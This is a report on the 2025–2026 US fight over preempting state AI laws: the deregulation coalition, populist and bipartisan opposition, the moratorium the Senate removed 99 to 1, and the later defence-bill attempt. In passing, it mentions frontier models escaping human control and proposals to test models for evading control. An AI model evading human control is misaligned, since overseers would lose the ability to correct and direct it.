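# Populist-right and bipartisan resistance to the campaign against AI safety rules, 2025–2026

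## Who fought over AI rules, and which bodies decide them

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have filled part of the gap. By mid-2025 they had enacted dozens of AI laws, on subjects such as deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the imitation of musicians. During 2025 and 2026, an alliance of White House advisers, technology investors and AI companies tried to stop states from enforcing such laws and to keep the federal government from imposing strict safety rules. Critics call this deregulation coalition anti-safety, while its members say they defend innovation and a single national rule.

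Their opponents had little else in common. They included most Democrats in Congress, governors of both parties, child-safety campaigners, and state attorneys general, who are the states' chief legal officers and can sue companies under consumer-protection law. They also included the populist right, conservatives who distrust large technology companies and put workers, families, religion and state powers ahead of fast AI development.

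Much of the dispute was over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The boldest attempt at preemption was the 2025 moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. It would not have paused AI development.

### The deregulation coalition and its case

David Sacks, a technology investor, was the coalition's main voice in government. He served as the White House "AI and crypto czar" until March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit on his appointment and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, took the same side.

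The most committed member of the campaign against AI safety rules outside government was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, traced its ties to the administration: Marc Andreessen gave millions to Trump's 2024 campaign, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, worked under Sacks on AI policy. Meta and OpenAI lobbied for the same end. Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also funded super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Insurance Journal (2025) described Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws as the culmination of months of lobbying by AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and by Andreessen Horowitz.

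The coalition's case starts from the fact that a developer may design a model in one state, train it in a second, run it on servers in a third and sell it in all fifty. In a post quoted by the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2025), Sacks argued that this is plainly interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. He warned that without a federal rule, developers would face fifty regimes that often contradict each other.

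The coalition liked to cite the number of AI bills introduced in the states. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told the White House in March 2025 that state legislators had already introduced 781 that year, and by September Meta's figure was 1,100, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). The number of bills is a poor measure of regulatory burden, since the states had enacted only dozens of AI laws over several years.

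Sacks also argued against conservatives who wanted their own states to protect them from biased AI. He said California has the larger market and most of the developers, so its laws could shape the products used in Texas or Florida whatever those states passed. Some of those conservatives replied that a later Democratic administration could use a single federal standard against them.

*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), written for a16z, argues that a patchwork of state laws would protect incumbents. A large platform may employ hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign some to state compliance, while a start-up may have no full-time lawyer and must take engineers off its product whenever a state changes the rules. This reasoning is sound, but it does little to explain why Meta, Google and Microsoft, which could most easily comply with differing state laws,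 also wanted to end the patchwork. Legislators can also answer the objection by exempting small developers, and a16z's own *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* recommends a similar exemption, for less powerful models, from the disclosure rules it proposes.

Competition with China was the most influential argument against AI rules in Washington. Lehane gave the most exact version, arguing that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden of compliance falls on the American companies. In June 2026, Sacks estimated the American lead at six to nine months. He told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that the US could lose that lead if it created an "FDA for AI", an agency that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi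 K3 took first place in a ranking of coding ability, and Sacks called the result "concerning", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

The strength of the argument about competition with China depends on how long a given rule would delay an American developer. Requiring developers to publish a safety report would delay them far less than requiring them to wait for federal approval. Rivalry with China can also lead to support for new restrictions. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the coalition's fiercest opponents, wants to beat China by denying Chinese companies American chips and investment.

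In its most careful proposals, the coalition accepted a good deal of regulation, divided between Congress and the states. The a16z roadmap would have Congress regulate how companies develop models and leave states to punish harmful uses under their ordinary laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. It would also require parental controls for minors and a federal office to test models for dangerous abilities, including evading human control. Sacks likewise said that states could go on regulating child safety. But the 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws before there was a federal standard to replace them, and opponents doubted that one would follow. Senator Marsha Blackburn told Mitchell that the companies' allies were "generally not that interested" in any type of regulation.

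### The resistance and its motives

Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now host of the *War Room* podcast, attacked the AI companies on the widest range of issues, starting with jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, and Bannon told his audience to expect mass unemployment among people under 30, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). He meant young people in administrative and technical work, who are not the usual constituency of a blue-collar movement. Charlie Kirk, another leading activist on the right, observed with some satisfaction that college-educated Democrats would suffer first. Bannon, by contrast, was by January 2026 blaming fear of AI for Trump's falling approval among young voters, though the polls he was referring to showed only the fall,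 not its cause.

Bannon's second charge is oligarchy, which goes back to the 2008 financial crisis. In The Harvard Salient's *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, he recalled that the government rescued Goldman Sachs, his former employer, while his father sold AT&T shares he had held for decades. He expects AI to repeat the pattern. He says the companies point to the Chinese Communist Party to escape antitrust enforcement and claim public money, while ordinary taxpayers bear the risk. He therefore sees the China argument largely as a pretext, although he grants that dependence on a few firms has left the US in "a horrible situation".

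The "singularity" usually means the point at which AI can improve itself and humans can no longer predict or control its progress. Bannon uses the word more broadly, for the convergence of AI with robotics, gene editing, brain implants and advanced chips, which he fears will end in an "enhanced" human being. He argues that children whose parents refuse to alter them will lose out to children whose parents agree. He also objects on religious grounds, and Salon quoted him accusing AI's leaders of pursuing eternal life because they do not believe in the foundations of the Judeo-Christian West.

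Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, shares some of this language. In a September 2025 speech, he attacked transhumanism, the project of overcoming natural human limits, as a plan for "replacing common people" (Adams, 2025, *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People*). He also has practical concerns, and in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* he named jobs, data centers and safety as the questions of the day. Compact's *Josh Hawley* credits him with hearings on the dangers of chatbots to children and a bipartisan bill to keep data centers from raising energy costs. In June 2026 he took his complaint against the AI giants to the Teamsters union's convention, an unusual venue for a Republican.

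Blackburn's interest is partly local. Her state, Tennessee, is the home of country music, and the moratorium would have endangered its law against using AI to imitate musicians and artists without authorization. In June 2025 she told Bloomberg Government, in *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*, that Congress could not prohibit states from protecting their people, including creative workers. Her other cause is protecting children. She does not object in principle to a single national rule and has proposed one herself, with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

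Governors cared more about who sets AI rules. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, said of his own AI proposals, "We have a right to do this." The Daily Upside reported in *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter, written by a Republican legislator from South Carolina, against federal attempts to curtail state AI laws. Defending a state's power to regulate AI does not necessarily mean wanting strict rules. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, signed a law in September 2025 that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety reports, but he also vetoed a bill to restrict minors' use of AI tools.

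Most Democrats came to AI rules through consumer protection. *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, from Straight Arrow News, describes proposals from two of them. Representative Greg Casar of Texas would bar companies from using personal data to set individual prices or wages. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would place legal duties on AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, and have the Federal Trade Commission enforce those duties.

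### Where these motives meet the fear of catastrophe

Researchers who speak of catastrophic AI risk mostly mean two dangers from frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Such a model might help someone build a biological weapon or cripple vital infrastructure, or it might escape human control.

Part of the populist right came to share both fears. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. The letter, published in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), warns of bioweapons, attacks on infrastructure and the manipulation of financial markets, and cites nuclear systems and aviation as comparisons. Most of it resembles what AI safety researchers write. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum,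 2026) reports that in September Bannon followed Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, onto a stage in Washington and praised his summary of the risk of losing control.

The agreement has limits. A frontier model that was perfectly obedient and impossible to misuse would remove the fear of catastrophe, but it would make Bannon's first two complaints worse, because a reliable model replaces more clerks and enriches its owners faster. It would also leave his objection to enhanced humans unaddressed. Systems much weaker than the frontier harm children and artists. Companion chatbots, which people use for continuing personal or emotional conversation, can harm a teenager even if they can't help anyone make a bioweapon. A law requiring bioweapon tests for new models and a Nashville songwriter's copyright claim address separate problems, so neither can substitute for the other.

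Trust is also an issue between populists and AI safety advocates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts "AI Safety" and "MAGA Populists" as separate camps and identifies Anthropic as a large funder of the safety camp. Bannon has called Anthropic's chief executive one of the "four horsemen of the apocalypse", along with Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

These differences gave the deregulation coalition something to bargain with. Sacks's offer to leave child safety to the states met much of Blackburn's demand but none of Bannon's.

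### Who has the power to decide

A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, a written instruction that needs no vote in Congress, but an order cannot cancel a state law. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told Sacks and Kratsios to recommend a bill that would preempt them. The challenges would still have to succeed in court, and Congress would have to pass the bill. Nine months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to Lehane's letter that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

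Congress can displace state law because the Constitution makes federal law prevail where the two conflict. Courts can strike down a state law if it conflicts with a federal statute or, even where Congress has passed nothing, if it burdens interstate commerce too heavily. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes the second argument against state laws that impose large costs on out-of-state developers for little local benefit. Challenging state laws in court is slow and piecemeal because a court rules only on the law before it.

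States may legislate unless Congress or a court stops them. Deadlock in Washington therefore left state AI laws in place, and the deregulation coalition had to win a vote or a lawsuit to overturn them. The same deadlock also hindered anyone who wanted new federal safety rules.

The Senate was the hardest place to win. In 2025 Republicans held 53 of its 100 seats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate, but budget reconciliation, a special procedure for budget measures, requires only a simple majority. If all 100 senators voted and the 47 on the Democratic side opposed a measure, three Republican defections would produce a tie that Vice President JD Vance could break in its favour, but a fourth would defeat it 51 to 49. Four Republicans could also join the Democrats to strike a single provision from a larger bill.

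That was why the moratorium's sponsors put it into Trump's tax bill, and why a handful of doubters mattered. In June 2025 Bloomberg Government reported that at least four Republican senators had reservations. Hawley and Blackburn had vowed to remove the provision, Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep their freedom to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long". Under reconciliation, senators can also object to provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the bill before turning against the moratorium, hoped the Senate parliamentarian would remove the moratorium on that ground.

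An ordinary preemption bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, which meant all 53 Republicans and seven Democrats. Each Republican who opposed it had to be replaced by another Democrat, so without Hawley and Blackburn the sponsors needed nine. The same threshold applied to safety bills. If Hawley brought one to the floor with all 47 Democrats behind him, he would still need 12 more Republicans.

By this arithmetic, the moratorium should have passed or failed by a vote or two, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. The deregulation coalition got most of what it wanted from Trump, even though Bannon helped elect him and the signatories of the May 2026 letter wrote to him as loyal allies. It got little from Congress, and in the states it won some contests and lost others. The puzzle is why the coalition, with much the same people and arguments in each place, did best with the president its populist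 opponents had helped elect.

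## The ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1

### The House text

The moratorium began as a subsection of the Republican tax and budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Section 43201(c) would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the clause along party lines in mid-May 2025. Branch and Beller (2025), in *Buried in Congress's Budget Bill is a Push to Halt AI Oversight*, complained that it was getting far less scrutiny than the bill's cuts to Medicaid. The full House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Sullivan (2025), in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*, pointed out that the clause was still inside a section on modernizing the federal government's computer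 systems.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. Congress has often overridden state laws, but it has normally replaced them with a federal rule, as it did for food labels in 1990. The House text contained no such rule, so it went further than most of the industry had asked. OpenAI had wanted preemption with a voluntary national framework, and Google had wanted a unified framework for frontier models. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the moratorium in the House, had told a technology conference in February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

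The ban applied only to enforcement, so a state could still pass an AI law, but few legislatures would bother if nobody could enforce it until 2035. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states could still prosecute people who spread sexual deepfakes, because the ban spared criminal penalties, but victims would lose the right to sue that some state laws had given them. She added that a state could still set rules for AI it developed itself, but not for AI it bought.

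The House text also seemed to exempt laws that treat AI like everything else, such as a general fraud or privacy statute, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*. Much of the later argument was about the scope of that exemption, because many consumer laws single out machines. Arkansas, for example, has banned telemarketing by automatic dialer since 1981. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell argued that such laws would be blocked because they treat a machine that dials numbers differently from a person who does. This was a hostile reading, since hardly anyone would call a 1981 dialer AI, but a telemarketer's lawyer could have argued the same in court.

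On June 3, twelve days after the House vote, Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted on X that she had not known the clause was in the bill. "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there," she wrote, in a post quoted in Nguyen's July 2025 report for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. The bill was 940 pages long, so she was probably not the only member who had missed the clause. If she had voted no and no other vote had changed, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215, although party leaders might have found another vote. She promised to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium in it. Her main complaint was that the moratorium violated states' rights, but she also said she would not vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

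### Cruz's rewrite

A flat ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget, so it risked removal under the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate may include in a reconciliation bill. Fortune (2025) reported in May that even Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who favored the ban, was unsure it could get through the Senate.

Ted Cruz of Texas, chairman of the Commerce Committee, got around the Byrd Rule by making the ban a condition of federal funding. His text of June 5 added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for bringing internet service to places that lack it. States could receive a share of the new money only if they paused their AI rules, according to Roll Call (2025). By late June the bill called the ban a "temporary pause", Axios (2025) reported. Senator John Cornyn and Vice President Vance predicted that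 the parliamentarian, who advises on what the rule permits, would reject the provision anyway. She accepted it on June 21, which surprised lobbyists on both sides.

Cruz insisted that the pause was voluntary, and his committee said states could ignore the conditions if they did not want any of the $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, disagreed after reading the text published on June 25 (*The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage*, 2025). Cruz had written the pause into the statute that governs all of BEAD, and the conditions covered money available under "this section", which the center took to mean the whole program. Every state would have to certify compliance, even if it took none of the new money. If the Commerce Department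 rejected a state's certificate, it could withhold funds or cancel awards already promised.

The threat was credible because no state had yet received its full award. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it more credible by posting that the bill "ends the chaos of 50 different state laws", which an optional program could do only if every state joined.

The parliamentarian then reopened the question and ruled on June 27 that the provision complied with the Byrd Rule as long as its conditions applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). "The issue is settled," Cruz said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*. The new wording removed the broadest threat, but a state that accepted any of the new money would still put its entire BEAD share at risk, Obsolete reported. Divided evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million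 a state. Utah's existing allocation was $317 million, according to the committee, so Utah would have risked more than thirty times what it stood to gain.

The rewrite also made the moratorium much weaker against the states that most worried the deregulation coalition. Montana and New York were due similar amounts of BEAD money, but Montana's equaled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. New York or California could turn down the new funds and keep its AI laws. The states most tempted to accept were rural and Republican, and had less AI regulation to suspend. In a letter to Senate leaders, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) likewise predicted that many states would opt out and leave the patchwork in place. The bill was supposed to address Sacks's complaint that California was writing rules for Texas, but California could have kept those rules by declining the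 money.

### The opponents and their reasons

The first organized opposition came from officials whose work the moratorium would have stopped. In May, 40 attorneys general of both parties signed a letter to Congress through their national association. They called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms", a phrase Cantwell's staff reprinted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*. Their examples were ordinary consumer cases: sexually explicit deepfakes, deceptive political ads, phone scams and software that landlords use to set rents. Attorneys general enforce state law, so a ban on enforcement would have affected them more directly than the legislators who write the laws.

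On June 3, 260 state legislators from all 50 states also wrote to Congress to object. They were split almost evenly by party, with 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*. The country has more than 7,000 state legislators, so the letter does not show what most of them thought.

Seventeen Republican governors (2025), led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, wrote to the leaders of both chambers on June 27. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of American AI dominance, and asked Congress to remove only this provision. They described their states' protections, including an Arkansas ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah rule that businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. They objected that these protections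 would have to wait for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also complained that Congress was "burying" the provision in a larger bill without a public debate.

The think tanks on the right and left had even less in common. The Heritage Foundation, which produced the Project 2025 plan for Trump's second term, objected that the ban would stop states from curbing "Big Tech's worst abuses" without offering federal safeguards in return. Heritage's Daniel Cochrane (2025) made that case in *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers*, which Fox News published the day after Cruz released his text. The Center for American Progress worried about automated firings and denials of health insurance. Heritage wanted to protect families and the center wanted to protect workers and patients, but they did not have to agree on how states should use their powers to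 support a bill that left those powers alone.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, publicly opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" in The New York Times, although he sympathized with the wish for simpler rules.

The ban had many well-funded supporters. Cruz's committee published endorsements from the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the Club for Growth, a conservative group that favors low taxes and light regulation. The American Innovators Network endorsed the ban on behalf of start-ups. American Edge, which Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, said it was spending a seven-figure sum on advertising. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the measure was the top priority of Microsoft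 and Meta, among others.

By putting the moratorium in a budget bill, its supporters lost possible Democratic allies. Some prominent Democrats had sided with the industry before. Nancy Pelosi had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from the largest models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. But no Democrat was going to help save part of Trump's signature tax bill. A political consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the companies had not fully anticipated this. Reconciliation lowered the number of votes the supporters needed, but nearly all of those votes had to come from Republicans.

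### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's laws without being the senator who held up the president's bill. Axios (2025) reported that in the last week of June she privately offered Cruz a two-year version of the ban that would have exempted existing state AI laws, civil lawsuits over wrongful harm and laws on children's online safety. On Sunday, June 29, the two senators announced a deal that gave her much less than she had proposed.

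The change to the length was simple. The pause would last five years, down from ten but more than twice what Blackburn had proposed.

The exemptions were harder to interpret. Cruz's earlier text had already exempted "generally applicable" laws. The compromise added examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the right to control one's own name, image, voice or likeness. The last of these was included for the ELVIS Act, Tennessee's 2024 law against imitating artists' voices. The compromise also mentioned common law, the rules that courts have built up through their decisions.

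The compromise added that the exempted laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models or systems, and only as far as was reasonable to carry out the laws' broader purposes. It did not define "undue" or "disproportionate" burden.

At 9:55 that night, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, published *The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), which argued that the limit probably cancelled the exemptions. They thought a court would more likely apply the limit to the whole list than only to the last item, common law, as a defender of the ELVIS Act might argue. Their reasons were a comma and the fact that common law is general by nature and would rarely burden AI in particular. On their reading, the ELVIS Act had to pass the test and would probably fail, since nearly all of its effect falls on AI companies. A law written to deal with a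 problem that AI created will burden AI more than other technologies, so many of the child-safety laws that Blackburn wanted to save would be at risk for the same reason.

They also thought companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing a law. So even a state that eventually won might spend much of the five years in court. Cantwell and the coalition of over 130 organizations went further and said states would have to prove that their laws were not too burdensome. The clause as Cantwell quoted it doesn't assign the burden of proof, so this was a prediction about how courts would handle it.

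Thierer, who came up with the idea of the moratorium, defended the deal in the R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. He expected states to exploit the exemptions by disguising AI rules as general laws, and he did not think the limit would undercut those exemptions. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who also supported the moratorium, said in Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* that the longer list made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive. But Thierer also wrote that the new language "clarifies what was already true", which would mean Blackburn had won very little beyond a shorter pause. On Arnold and Bullock's reading, she had accepted a test that could remove protection from some general laws that the earlier text had exempted outright, such as data protection laws. Under either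 reading, she did not get the clear exemption for the ELVIS Act that she had asked for a few days before.

She accepted it partly for tactical reasons. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites Politico's reporting that she thought the deal would make Cruz more likely to advance her Kids Online Safety Act. She may also have believed her own public description of the text. In a statement quoted by PYMNTS, she said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to "exempt state laws that protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

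### How the deal collapsed

By Monday morning, June 30, most people following the bill thought the moratorium was safe. Nguyen's account of the next twenty hours centers on Bannon and Mike Davis, a lawyer close to Trump who runs the conservative Article III Project. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon had assumed that a deal good enough for Blackburn was good enough for his audience. Davis told him the deal was "actually worse than the original". Davis was exaggerating, since the pause was now half as long, but on Arnold and Bullock's reading some of the exemptions were worse.

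Davis and Bannon spent the day attacking what they called "AI amnesty" and urging listeners to contact their senators. Davis later said this produced 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. That would average about 170 for each of the 53 Republican senators, enough to keep an office's phones busy for a day, though interest groups have produced far larger campaigns. The private calls may have mattered more. Bannon said he told Blackburn that his audience would back her and that she did not have to compromise, which was more an offer of protection than a threat.

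At about 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had abandoned the deal, while a Republican aide was still telling reporters otherwise. Two hours later Blackburn confirmed it, saying that the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment to strike the moratorium, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, soon joined them.

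Bannon and Davis took credit for the moratorium's removal. Republican staffers, conservative technology lobbyists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also credited them. Van Beek's view deserves some weight because the institute had fought the moratorium itself and could have claimed the victory. However, Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

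Others were also pressing Blackburn. Advocacy groups sent Arnold and Bullock's analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, and *Who really won the moratorium fight?* credits these groups alongside Bannon and Davis. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session*, a conservative account, attributes her withdrawal to child-safety advocates, Republican governors and House Republicans, and does not mention Bannon. These explanations are broadly compatible. The legal analysis gave Blackburn a reason to leave the deal, and the populists' support made leaving safer on the night when Trump most wanted loyalty. She had also been the deal's weakest supporter, and less than two weeks earlier had appeared with Cantwell at an event about the harm the moratorium would do.

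Trump could still have intervened. Cruz told the Senate that the president had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", according to *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. Supporters expected Trump to endorse it publicly at about 1 a.m., which would have given wavering Republicans a reason to keep supporting it, but he made no statement. Davis said he had spent the evening urging "the key people in the Trump administration" not to back it. He is the only source for the idea that his calls kept Trump quiet. Trump also wanted to sign the bill by July 4, and the moratorium was putting votes at risk in the House, which gave him another reason not to endorse it.

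Greene's threat put the bill at risk, though less than she suggested. The House approved the final bill on July 3 by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. If the moratorium had stayed in and Greene had voted no as she promised, the bill would still have passed by 217 to 215. One more defection would have defeated it by producing a tie.

### What 99 to 1 measures

The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, during a session with at least 45 votes on amendments. The moratorium's author was among the 99 senators who voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

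Cruz had already conceded, saying he regretted that he and Blackburn had failed to agree. He suggested adopting her amendment by voice vote, which would not record how each senator voted. Axios reported that Blackburn asked for a roll call. Republicans who had supported the moratorium all week then had to vote to remove it or go on record for a provision that its own sponsor had given up. All but one voted to remove it. The 99 votes are good evidence that senators did not want to defend the moratorium once it was lost, but not of how many had opposed it before then.

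Republicans' actions before the vote give a better estimate of their opposition. Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had reportedly signed Blackburn's letter asking Majority Leader John Thune to remove the moratorium, and Collins had signed on to the amendment before the outcome was certain. With Blackburn, that makes four firm opponents by Monday night. Ron Johnson, Rick Scott and Kevin Cramer of North Dakota had voiced doubts without committing themselves, although Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* counts Johnson among the rebels.

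That makes between four and seven Republicans who objected to the ban, compared with the 52 who voted to strike it. If senators had voted according to their actual views on Monday night, those Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic side would have struck it by between 51 to 49 and 54 to 46. The estimate could be too low, because senators often keep their objections to a president's bill private. Collins had played little part in the debate before she signed on, and there may have been others like her.

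The governors' letter suggests that many Republican senators had reason to object. Sixteen of the 17 states had two Republican senators (Georgia had two Democrats), so 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Thune, came from a state whose Republican governor had asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Only three of those 32, Blackburn, Hawley and Cramer, were among the seven who had objected or expressed doubt. The others apparently weighed a governor's letter against the president's deadline and kept quiet. Some may have been relieved to vote to remove the moratorium at 4 a.m., but they had not been willing to cause its defeat.

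*Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports Cruz's claim that the compromise would have passed "easily" if Blackburn had stuck to it. The same count suggests that it would have survived, though perhaps not easily. If Hawley, Paul and Collins had voted to strike the moratorium without her, the vote would have been 50–50, and an amendment fails on a tie. One more Republican would have been enough to remove it. Johnson had mainly complained about the length, so the cut to five years might have satisfied him, but the positions of Scott and Cramer are harder to guess. Blackburn's change of mind therefore decided the result and led to most of the lopsided margin.

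Before the vote, the moratorium's opponents had feared that Thune would restore it through a "wraparound" amendment, a late package of the majority's priorities that usually passes on party lines. He could have done that after losing by 51 to 49, but it would have been much harder a few hours after 52 Republicans had voted by name to remove the provision.

*Who really won the moratorium fight?* treats the result as a victory for opponents of the technology industry, and only incidentally for people worried about catastrophic risk. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation had helped build the opposition, but Blackburn had been ready to accept a deal once she thought it protected children and artists. The article argues that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, like SB 1047, would probably have passed. That is a reasonable guess about Blackburn, but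 less so about Paul and the governors, who objected to Washington taking power from the states and had the same reason to resist a narrower ban.

Trump signed the bill on July 4 without the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium had started, had already promised to try again, saying, "We're still gonna work it."

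## The failed attempt to override state AI laws through the 2025 defence bill

### Why the coalition chose the defense bill

The second attempt to preempt state AI laws came four and a half months after the Senate vote. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that House Republicans were looking at adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual military policy bill, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*.

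Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members try to attach unrelated measures to it. That fall the negotiators were also discussing housing policy and sanctions on Syria. MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the House and the Senate had each passed a version without AI preemption. But negotiators from the two chambers merge their versions into one text, and each chamber then votes on the whole. If negotiators added preemption at that stage, senators would not have to vote on it separately, unlike in July. A senator who disliked it would have to accept it or vote against the year's defense bill.

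The defense bill also avoided the Byrd Rule, but the sponsors gave up reconciliation's simple majority and needed 60 votes in the Senate.

Trump had stayed silent on the night the July compromise collapsed, but he spoke early in the debate over the defence bill. Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) reported that on November 18 he called on Truth Social for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes" and said it could protect children and prevent censorship. He did not describe the standard, but NDTV quoted him telling Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

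Sacks and Scalise ran the campaign in Congress, mainly targeting emerging rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, again backed preemption, as did Meta, OpenAI and Google. The nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a $100 million industry super PAC, told policymakers in advertisements that national standards could protect children and jobs while American companies won the AI race.

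Supporters of the override now relied more on economic arguments. Trump said state overregulation threatened the AI investment that was driving growth, and on November 24 Sacks warned that a reversal of that investment could cause a recession. Such damage is hard to find in the 2025 figures, since AI investment boomed in the same year that 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures. However, California's law on frontier models would not take effect until January 2026, so the boom is weak evidence of how the strictest rules would affect the economy.

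### DeSantis's case against preemption

Ron DeSantis publicly opposed the plan a few hours before Trump endorsed it. In posts quoted by MRC Free Speech America, he called it "a subsidy to Big Tech" that would stop states from acting against censorship of political speech, apps that prey on children, theft of intellectual property, and data centers' demands on power and water. He also argued that because AI was the most significant economic and cultural change under way, people should be able to direct it through the governments they elect. The deregulation coalition agreed that AI was this important, but concluded that it should therefore not be left to fifty state legislatures.

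In a later post, quoted in Raw Story's *National GOP reamed by Ron DeSantis over AI oversight*, DeSantis said that Congress could "theoretically" override state laws but an executive order could not. He objected that Congress had not offered a "coherent regulatory scheme" and only wanted to block the states for ten years, which he called "an AI amnesty". This objection is narrower than the one about self-government. A serious federal law would answer it, but would still take the decision away from Florida's voters.

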